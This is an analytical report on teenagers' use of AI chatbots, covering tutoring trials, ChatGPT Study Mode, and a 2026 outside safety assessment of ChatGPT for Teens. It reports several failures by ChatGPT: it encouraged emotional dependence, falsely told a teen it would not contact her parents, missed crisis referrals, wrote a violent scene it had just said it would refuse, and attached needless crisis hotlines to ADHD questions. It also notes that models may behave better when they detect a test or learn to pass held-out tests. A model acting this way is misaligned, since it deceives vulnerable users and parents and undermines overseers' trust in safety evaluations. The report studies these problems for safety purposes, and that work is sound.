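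Of the pupils who had received written hints, 56% correctly answered the first question of the next topic, compared with 61% of those with a human tutor and 66% of those with LearnLM. The gap between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance, but LearnLM's advantage over written hints is clear. However, no group used an ordinary chatbot or worked without help, and a teenager at home has nobody checking the AI's messages.

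*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025) describes a trial in four high-school classes learning English, where interactive sessions replaced some students' ordinary homework. These students learned at least as much as the others, and one group learned more. Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung later gave all their students an AI tutor but chose the order of problems individually for some of them. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, according to the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*. This trial supports adjusting difficulty to the learner, but it can't show whether the tutor was better than no tutor.

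The clearest contrary evidence comes from a trial with undergraduates. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had students study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards and were still somewhat ahead a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The students probably chose how to use it, so part of that difference may come from existing differences between the two groups.

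What the AI replaced may explain why the two results differ. In Turkey, it replaced solving problems, which was the skill the exam tested. The undergraduates with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, and their test was about the topic. So an ordinary chatbot may help a pupil learn about the causes of the First World War but stop her from learning to solve equations. None of the later trials gave adolescents an ordinary chatbot and then took it away, so the evidence for the 17% drop still comes from one school.

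### Whether the problem is specific to teenagers

Nobody has run the Turkish experiment with teenagers and adults side by side. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) offers the best indirect comparison. It uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by McGraw Hill, where the researchers work. The paper compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to enter into one.

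After ChatGPT came out, the time students spent on the word problems fell by 31.3% in high school, 26.9% in college and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Students can save time by understanding faster, but Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that they also learned less. The researchers inferred AI use from the type of problem, and younger pupils may have had less access to AI. Still, the similar declines in high school and college suggest that adolescents aren't the only ones who take shortcuts.

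Younger teenagers who struggle with executive function may be more inclined to use AI for schoolwork. Klarin, Hoff and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents’ use and perceived usefulness of generative AI for schoolwork*, surveyed two groups of Swedish students about their use of AI and about everyday problems with executive function, such as losing track of a task or acting on impulse. In the younger group, whose average age was 14, the 15% who used AI for schoolwork reported more of these problems than non-users did, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. In the older group, whose average age was 17, about half used AI, and users and non-users showed no clear difference.

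The review by Nagata and colleagues describes the link with AI use as if it held for adolescents in general, but the link appeared only in the younger group. This may be because the first pupils to use AI were unusual, and AI users as a group became more typical once half the school was using it.

In both groups, users with more executive-function problems found AI more useful for completing assignments. The correlation was 0.44 among the younger users and 0.29 among the older ones. It was also 0.29 when based on teachers' ratings of the older students. Older users with more of these problems were also slightly more likely to say that when they got stuck, they would rather ask an AI than try on their own.

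Both surveys were cross-sectional, so they can't show whether weak planning leads teenagers to use AI or whether using AI weakens their planning. They also didn't measure what anyone learned from using AI, and they included no adults.

Teenagers should therefore be treated differently mostly because of their situation. An accountant who asks ChatGPT to rearrange a formula usually just needs the result, but a 15-year-old who asks for the same thing is probably supposed to be learning how to do it. Adults who are studying should have the same tools as teenagers.

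### One problem, three replies

One of the practice problems in the Turkish experiment asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A chatbot could reply in three ways:

| Reply | What the chatbot writes | What the pupil has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "The first line is y = (2/3)x + 5/3, so its slope is 2/3. A parallel line has the same slope, so y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which gives 2x − 3y + 13 = 0." | Copy the last line |
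| Hint | "What do you know about the slopes of parallel lines? Start by finding the slope of the line you've been given." | Recall the rule and rearrange the equation |
| Check | "Now try the line through (1, 5) parallel to 4x − 2y + 1 = 0. How did you find the slope?" | Solve a new problem alone and explain a step |

The teachers expected some students to say that the slope of the first line was 2, because 2 is the number in front of x. If a student gives that answer, the chatbot can point out that the equation isn't yet in the form y = mx + c and ask her to rearrange it. This hint addresses her mistake and leaves the rest of the work to her.

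The check works best if repeating the mistake would give a different answer from the correct method. The correct slope in the new problem is 2, so the line is y = 2x + 3. A pupil who still takes the number in front of x as the slope will write y = 4x + 1. That line also passes through (1, 5), so testing the point won't reveal her error, but the chatbot will recognise it from her equation. If she solves the problem correctly, the chatbot should give no hint on the next one unless she asks. It could also set a similar problem a few days later, because an exam will require her to remember the method after a delay.

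### When a direct answer is right

According to Neugnot-Cerioli, product teams often ask when a model should answer directly and when it should guide a teenager's reasoning. A rule against ever giving answers would be too strict. If a pupil has finished a problem and wants to know whether she got it right, the chatbot should tell her, as GPT Tutor did. If she is working on a physics problem and has forgotten the formula for the area of a circle, she needs the formula, because she isn't practising geometry.

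Beginners may need a whole solution. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied worked algebra examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes than students who had spent the time solving problems themselves. For a student who has never seen a parallel-line question, a full solution followed by a check may work better than hints she can't use.

Too many questions can also make pupils give up. In the British trial, human tutors rewrote or edited about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and 44.3% of those edits changed the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described children who had the right answer and wanted to leave but kept getting prompts from LearnLM to explain it. A sensible default is to ask for one real attempt, give a hint or two, and then show the solution and set a similar problem.

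### Who controls Study Mode

OpenAI launched Study Mode in July 2025, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). It is mainly a prompt written with teachers and learning specialists, though OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* said the company planned to train the behaviour into its main models. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* says OpenAI designed it for college students, so a 13-year-old may find the questions too difficult.

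Informal tests in *TeachLM* (2025), a paper about training a different tutoring model, found that Study Mode and similar features from Anthropic and Google hardly checked what the student already knew. They mostly asked multiple-choice questions, which let a student recognise the answer without recalling it. ChatGPT also gave answers away with little prompting. OpenAI may have fixed some of this since.

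Study Mode is optional for most users of ChatGPT for Teens. Study Hours apply only if someone schedules them, and homework reminders "may suggest" the mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. A linked parent can make every new chat open in Study Mode. These settings control only how a chat starts, and testers have found ways to leave the mode afterwards.

An optional learning mode will probably miss the pupils who most need it. If those who struggle to plan value AI mainly for getting assignments finished, few of them will choose a slower route when a deadline is close. Making it the default would reach more of them. Some teenagers would switch to another chatbot, but the default would still do more good as long as fewer left than would have ignored the option.

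The best default would depend on the task. When a teenager pastes in what looks like a school exercise, the chatbot could start with a hint, whatever mode she is using, and otherwise answer normally. She should be able to turn off the hint for any question, because the system will sometimes mistake a crossword for homework. Parents of a 13-year-old might reasonably keep control of the setting, while a 17-year-old should manage her own. The chatbot should word any reminder as an offer of help, without accusing her of cheating, for the same reasons that it shouldn't lecture her when giving advice about a party.

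### What OpenAI has published about its gains

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it wrote that its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode had shown "promising gains in student performance". Lauren Jonas gave no figures at the launch, but OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* had reported one in March 2026. That figure comes from a randomised trial in which more than 300 college students revised for microeconomics and neuroscience exams in sessions of about 40 minutes. Some used one of two versions of Study Mode, and the rest used sources such as Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off.

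Students with access to Study Mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, enough to raise a score from 60 to 69. Neuroscience scores did not clearly differ, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. OpenAI said that its analysis was unfinished and that the important question was whether the gains would last.

These results are encouraging for college students but only weakly support a product aimed at teenagers. The trial included no high-school students. It also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the guiding questions helped or whether any access to ChatGPT would have done as well. The Turkish experiment made that comparison, and its main finding was the difference between its two chatbots.

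OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports a newer trial in which access to ChatGPT improved the work of more than 1,000 university students. But GPT Base also improved students' work while they had access to it.

OpenAI is studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, using new measures that include persistence and recall. In *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a commentator at Durham University is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. Persistence is worth measuring, but the suspicion is reasonable as long as OpenAI both designs the measures and sells the product. The study would be far more convincing if it randomly assigned students to ordinary ChatGPT or Study Mode, and their schools tested them all a few weeks later without either.

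## Checking that the safeguards work

A company can write sensible rules for protecting teenagers and still release a chatbot that breaks them. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT shouldn't encourage emotional dependence. But when Youth AI Safety Institute testers posed as teenagers and wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the worry and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Finding such gaps takes testing, and the tests have to be large and realistic enough to support what the company tells parents.

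### A test plan

Testing starts with a written description of the intended behaviour, precise enough for two people to agree on whether a reply fits it. OpenAI's rule against first-person violent role-play, including role-play that isn't graphic, is specific enough, while "Put teen safety first" is too vague. The description should also cover what a good reply contains. Before the institute ran its crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource. Deciding this in advance keeps testers from adjusting the standard to suit the replies.

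The next step is to write scenarios sorted by age and topic. A tester might write prompts for ages 13, 15 and 17 on alcohol, dieting, homework, friendship and suicidal thoughts, with a clearly risky, an ambiguous and a harmless version of each. The harmless versions matter because a chatbot that gave everyone a helpline number would pass every crisis test. The institute's psychiatrists judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies included one.

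Tests of single messages are easy to run and repeat, but they miss some failures that appear only in long conversations. In Common Sense Media's 2025 tests of four leading chatbots, quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*, performance "degraded dramatically" as conversations got longer. OpenAI tests long conversations with simulated users who react to each reply, and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 90.1% of the new model's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm followed the rules, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced.

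A small error rate per message adds up over a conversation. If errors were independent, 35% of ten-reply conversations would be error-free at the new model's rate, compared with 71% at the old model's. The true shares are likely to be higher because errors probably cluster in a few conversations. OpenAI also made these simulated users deliberately difficult. Even so, testers should report how many conversations contain a serious failure, as well as how many messages do.

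Clinicians and teenagers should then rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Clinicians can judge whether a reply is safe, and teenagers can say whether they understood it, found it patronising or would have read to the end. These judgements are easier when raters compare replies that give similar advice in different tones, like the pairs from the iRAISE workshop. The institute had at least three experts review each of its mental health prompts but didn't calculate how often they agreed. Teenagers might have noticed at once that replies became harder to read after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The institute found that replies to the same mental health prompts rose from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level, although they were about half as long.

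The company has to repeat all these checks whenever it changes the model, the hidden instructions or a classifier's threshold. OpenAI published at least five system cards in under 15 weeks, the latest being the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. At that pace, most of the tests have to run automatically. The company should also keep some scenarios away from the people who train the model, or the model may learn to pass the tests without learning the behaviour.

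### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 60 messages from suicidal teenagers and every reply is good. If the chatbot fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is:

*(1 − p)^n*

If a safeguard failed 5% of the time, it would pass all 60 runs only about 4.6% of the time, so a tester who sees 60 clean runs can be fairly confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 5%. But the test can't rule out lower rates. A safeguard that failed 1% of the time would pass all 60 runs 55% of the time.

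If a safeguard passes every test run, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 runs if one fails. If teenagers using a popular product have 100,000 conversations a year in which a safeguard is needed, a 5% failure rate means 5,000 failures, compared with 100 at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

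The shortcut only works if the runs resemble the conversations the tester cares about. Sending one message 3,000 times shows how the chatbot handles that message, but reveals little about how it would respond to a boy who phrases it differently. A test with few prompts also can't confirm a high success rate. A chatbot that passes all 30 prompts in a test could still fail almost 10% of the time, so the result doesn't show that it succeeds at least 95% of the time.

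### The October 2026 assessment

The institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens is the most detailed public test of the product. The institute's staff ran a set of prompts between 13 July and 17 August 2026, then repeated them on similar accounts after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each round. The accounts had stated ages from 13 to 17, and some were linked to a parent's account.

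These were the results for the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, all sent from accounts registered to a 13-year-old:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
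| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed 23% of warranted referrals before the launch and 26% after it. The second figure is the assessment's headline finding of more than one in four. The difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance, so the teenage version doesn't seem to have made referrals much rarer overall. The drop in hotlines and the rise in encouragement to talk to an adult are harder to explain by chance.

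The drop in replies that named a hotline was concentrated in a few topics. The share fell from 63% to 3% for depression, from 64% to 32% for psychosis, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. For substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%. Few teenagers call hotlines, so encouraging them to talk to an adult may help more. The institute tested only the replies, so its results can't show which approach helps more.

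The loss of follow-up questions is more worrying. Before the launch, almost every reply to these prompts contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. One prompt described a friend who had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. A reply to that prompt should ask where the friend is. Asking directly is also one of the few parts of a crisis response with trial evidence that it does no harm.

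The institute acknowledges that it can't tell whether the teenage settings caused any of these changes, because OpenAI was also changing its models. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, during the first round, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to run the same model with the teenage settings on and off.

The institute also sets "Red Lines" for five severe harms: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and reinforcing beliefs out of touch with reality. ChatGPT fell below the 95% threshold for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and reinforcing such beliefs. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource, and for eating disorders 83% did.

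The three failures were failures to recognise a crisis and refer the teenager to help. ChatGPT generally didn't help teenagers to harm themselves. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that clinical guidance and expert advice inform the threshold, and that vigilance matters more than precision when a miss can be fatal. That principle is reasonable, but the threshold is still a judgement, because no study shows that teenagers are safe at 95% and unsafe at 88%.

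### Missing alerts and unrecognised minors

To test parental alerts, the institute linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts. Its staff then posed as four teenagers in crisis, for between five minutes and an hour. One persona was a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. No parent received an alert.

In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI said were required and still produced no alerts, so the explanation doesn't cover every case. The delay also creates a risk, because a worried parent who links accounts in the evening may assume that alerts will work that night. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only after the institute's tests.

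The institute did receive four alerts during its broader crisis testing, in which single accounts sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks. The two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after the launch arrived within an hour. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That may be true, but the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for much longer, so the results fit OpenAI's explanation equally well. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a few days and then send one explicit message.

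ChatGPT also wrote, on an account with alerts turned on, that it wouldn't contact the teenager's parents. This is a problem even without further testing. A false promise of confidentiality may get a teenager to confide, but she will have good reason to feel betrayed when her mother gets an email.

To test age prediction, the staff used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote like young teenagers, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even after the staff said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this.

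OpenAI told Axios that a prediction can take up to two weeks, because the system relies on several signals rather than on what a user says. It said users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. So a seven-day test doesn't show that the system fails. Still, two weeks is a long time if a child has already given her age. The company could apply the full protections at once and check afterwards, since an adult who was joking about their age could correct the mistake with a selfie.

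### Friend-like replies and ways around the settings

The institute also sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were much the same after the launch as before, despite OpenAI's stricter rules. ChatGPT gave its favourite colour as "probably deep blue". When a tester confessed to a crush, it declined the romance but offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way". It agreed to talk all night when asked, and added a note about sleep.

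Naming a favourite colour is a small lapse, but agreeing to talk all night could make a teenager lose sleep. The institute also objects to phrases such as "that sounds upsetting" because they imply that the chatbot has feelings. This is probably too strict, since a chatbot needs some way to acknowledge distress. The institute's stronger point is that ChatGPT rarely suggested talking to a trusted adult when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT, though it reliably did so when the problem was another person.

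Testers also found several ways out of Study Mode. A pop-up often included a button labelled "Show me the answer". During Study Hours set by a parent, a teenager could delete the "@study" tag from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. With Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still finished the work in all 80 runs, up from about 80% before the launch. These runs used only two kinds of task, a set of maths problems and a history essay, though other tasks would probably give similar results.

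OpenAI told Axios that, after consulting teenagers and education experts, it chose to let teenagers leave Study Mode during Study Hours. That flexibility is defensible for a 17-year-old, but parents should know that the setting is only a default. Quiet Hours are meant to be stricter. They did close the app, but a teenager could reopen it by changing the device's time zone. Break reminders seemed to depend on the length of a single chat. Testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and none in three-hour sessions spread across several chats.

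### What held up

ChatGPT refused every request that the institute classed as romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch, though it sometimes answered in a partner's role when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" It generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating. When a 13-year-old persona asked about dieting, it wouldn't name a minimum number of calories or help her hide her habits from her mother, and it repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. The clinicians considered much of the crisis advice sound. Advice on friendship, family conflict, puberty and coming out was mostly suitable for the age group, and the hotlines ChatGPT named were current.

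ChatGPT handled violent role-play less consistently. In one test, it said it wouldn't act out a scene with someone threatening to harm themselves with a gun, and then wrote the scene. In another, a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory but did recommend talking to an adult.

These results suggest that OpenAI has been better at stopping ChatGPT from producing forbidden content than at getting it to help at the right moment. This is roughly what one would expect, because a model can often detect a forbidden request from a single message but may need the whole conversation to detect a crisis.

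### Whom to believe

OpenAI says the assessment doesn't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It told Axios that, in its own larger-scale data, the hotline resources displayed to under-18s increased during the same period. That could be true even if the institute is right, because more teenagers in crisis may have written to ChatGPT after the launch. For example, if 1,000 wrote before the launch and 33% saw a hotline, and 2,000 wrote afterwards and 23% saw one, the number who saw a hotline would have risen from 330 to 460. The useful figure is the share of teenagers in crisis who saw a hotline, which only OpenAI can provide.

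The institute isn't fully independent of the companies it assesses. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies. OpenAI has also credited Common Sense Media with input on teenage safety policies for other developers. The institute says it has full editorial control and showed OpenAI a draft only to check facts.

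The institute gave its worst rating, even though money from OpenAI would be a reason to suspect leniency. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules, which could make its judgements harsher. The counts of missed hotlines and unfinished safeguards are less open to either influence than the overall rating, because another group could send the same prompts and count again.

### OpenAI's scores and public benchmarks

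OpenAI published its first evaluations for users under 18 in the August system card. They use difficult examples based on real conversations, and the score is the share of replies that follow the rules for teenagers:

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
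| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

OpenAI warns that these scores don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use, and says that none of the differences from the earlier models was statistically significant. For eating disorders, a gap of 17 percentage points would fail a simple significance test only if each model had faced fewer than about 50 test conversations. The card doesn't give the sample size for these scores, but it should, because readers can't tell how precise the scores are without it.

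OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on all six topics, with the largest in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections switched on, and it cautions that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable. Two October publications from OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also have sections on under-18s. Regular publication would be more useful if every card included the same fixed tests, so that outsiders could track changes over time.

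OpenAI's August score of 98.7% for self-harm and the institute's 88% measure different things, so they need not conflict. OpenAI checks whether a reply contains something its rules forbid, while the institute checked whether the reply offered help. A kind answer that mentions no hotline, doctor or counsellor could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's.

Researchers have also built public benchmarks to test how safely models respond to minors. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) has 200 adversarial prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (Xing and colleagues, 2025) has 1,283 prompts for three age groups up to 18, and covers emotional dependency and privacy as well as dangerous content. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsuitable questions from children.

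Anyone who uses a benchmark should check what it rewards. A refusal counts as a success in *MinorBench* but as a failure in CR4T, which rewrites refusals into guidance, so a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other. Public prompts can also end up in training data. Common Sense Media notes that a company can raise its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm.

### What testers and automatic judges miss

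The institute's testers are adults who pose as teenagers. They can write a convincing message, but they don't have a teenager's slang, impatience or reasons for coming back the next night. They also use their accounts in unusual ways. Before the launch, testers used one account registered to a 13-year-old to send 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions. Safeguards that depend on an account's history may respond very differently to that account than to a teenager who has asked about homework for a year and then mentions suicide once.

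A language model can play simulated teenagers in thousands of conversations at low cost, but nobody knows how closely its messages match those of real users. In OpenAI's August results, the new model did worse on self-harm in simulations, while experiments with real users found no increase in bad replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. The simulations may have been unrealistically hostile, or the failures may have been too rare to show up among real users.

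A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, and the same limitation could apply to tests of safeguards for teenagers.

Automatic judges are language models that score replies, and OpenAI has used them in its safety evaluations. They work badly when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are unsafe, and a judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It will flag 278 replies, nearly three times the true number of failures. If the next model halves the unsafe replies to 50, the judge will flag 239, so a 50% drop in failures will look like a 14% drop. People should therefore check every flagged reply, along with a random sample of the ones that passed.

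### Why a good score doesn't show benefit

Even a perfect test of a chatbot's behaviour shows only what it writes, not how it affects teenagers. In the Turkish experiment, GPT Tutor mostly worked as its designers intended, but its users learned no more than students who used books. Similarly, a chatbot could name a hotline every time without any more teenagers getting help.

A safeguard can pass every test and still leave teenagers worse off if it annoys them so much that they switch to an app with no protections. Examining replies wouldn't reveal this. According to *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI*, current testing protocols also aren't designed to detect harms that build up over many conversations, such as dependency or constant reassurance-seeking. Each reply in a month of nightly conversations might be acceptable even if the overall pattern is harmful.

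Behaviour tests are still necessary. They are quick and catch dangerous replies before a teenager sees them, and a chatbot should pass these tests before anyone runs a trial of it with teenagers.

### An ethical trial with teenagers

Companies already experiment on their users. An hour into one of the institute's conversations about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked a tester posing as a teenager to rate the app. During another conversation, about hearing voices, it asked which of two replies the tester preferred. A proper trial would have to treat its participants more carefully.

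Such a trial should compare two versions only where nobody knows which is better. It would be wrong to withhold crisis support from half the participants, but nobody knows how best to answer a boy who is embarrassed about a class presentation. One group could use ChatGPT for Teens as it is. The other could get a version that suggests one coping step and someone to talk to, then ends the conversation. Both groups would have the same protections in an emergency.

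The main outcome should be a wellbeing score, because a version that just irritated teenagers would reduce emotional reliance without helping anyone. The researchers should also measure reliance, sleep on school nights, loneliness, and whether participants told a person about their problems. They should publish this list before the study starts, so that they can't choose the most flattering result later. They should also ask participants whether they use other chatbots, since a teenager who leaves for a companion app would look like a success in OpenAI's data.

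**Size and length.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the trial needs about 1,570 teenagers in each group. If a fifth drop out, it has to recruit about 4,000. But if 5% of those who remain are heavy users, there will be only about 160 of them, and the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect among them would be about 0.44. The researchers should therefore recruit extra heavy users, about 800 in total to detect a difference of 0.2 among them. The trial could last one school term of 12 weeks, with a final survey three months later. Four weeks would be too short, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults' attachment to a chatbot grew mostly in the last week.

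**Stopping rules.** An independent board that includes clinicians should review serious events, such as suicide attempts, as they happen. If the two versions were equally safe, the new version's group would have 10 or more of the first 12 events only about 2% of the time, so the board could pause the trial if that happened. It should require much stronger evidence to end the trial early because the new version seems to help. If the new version has no real benefit, researchers who test for one five times at the usual 5% threshold will still find one about 14% of the time.

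Both the teenager and a parent should normally consent to a study, and the teenager should be able to leave it without losing their account. The researchers need to explain beforehand when they would break confidentiality. Requiring a parent's permission will exclude some teenagers whose parents don't know they confide in a chatbot, and they may be the ones the chatbot affects most. In the United States, an ethics board can waive parental permission in some circumstances, which may be reasonable for 16- and 17-year-olds in a low-risk study.

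### The data outsiders need

Researchers can't run a trial like this without the company, because they would need to know which version each participant used and when, which model answered, how long each conversation lasted, and whether the system showed a hotline or sent an alert. They would need only a few of the transcripts. Participants could give separate consent for those, and the researchers could read them on a secure system with the names removed. Their contract with the company should let them publish whatever they find.

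OpenAI could publish some of the most useful figures without running a trial: how often its age prediction mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors, how long it takes to move a minor to the teen safeguards, what share of teenagers have an account linked to a parent's, and what share of serious disclosures lead to an alert. The share of linked accounts matters because Torney and Radesky argue that parental controls don't help most families, who either don't understand or don't adopt them.

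The institute has asked OpenAI for access to products before and after release, data that would help outsiders build better tests, and the results of the company's internal assessments. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The same article describes new limits on practical weapons information for under-18s, so the rules have changed since the institute finished testing. For the Community Safety Report to be useful, OpenAI would need to give each figure's sample size and the date and version of the product it describes.
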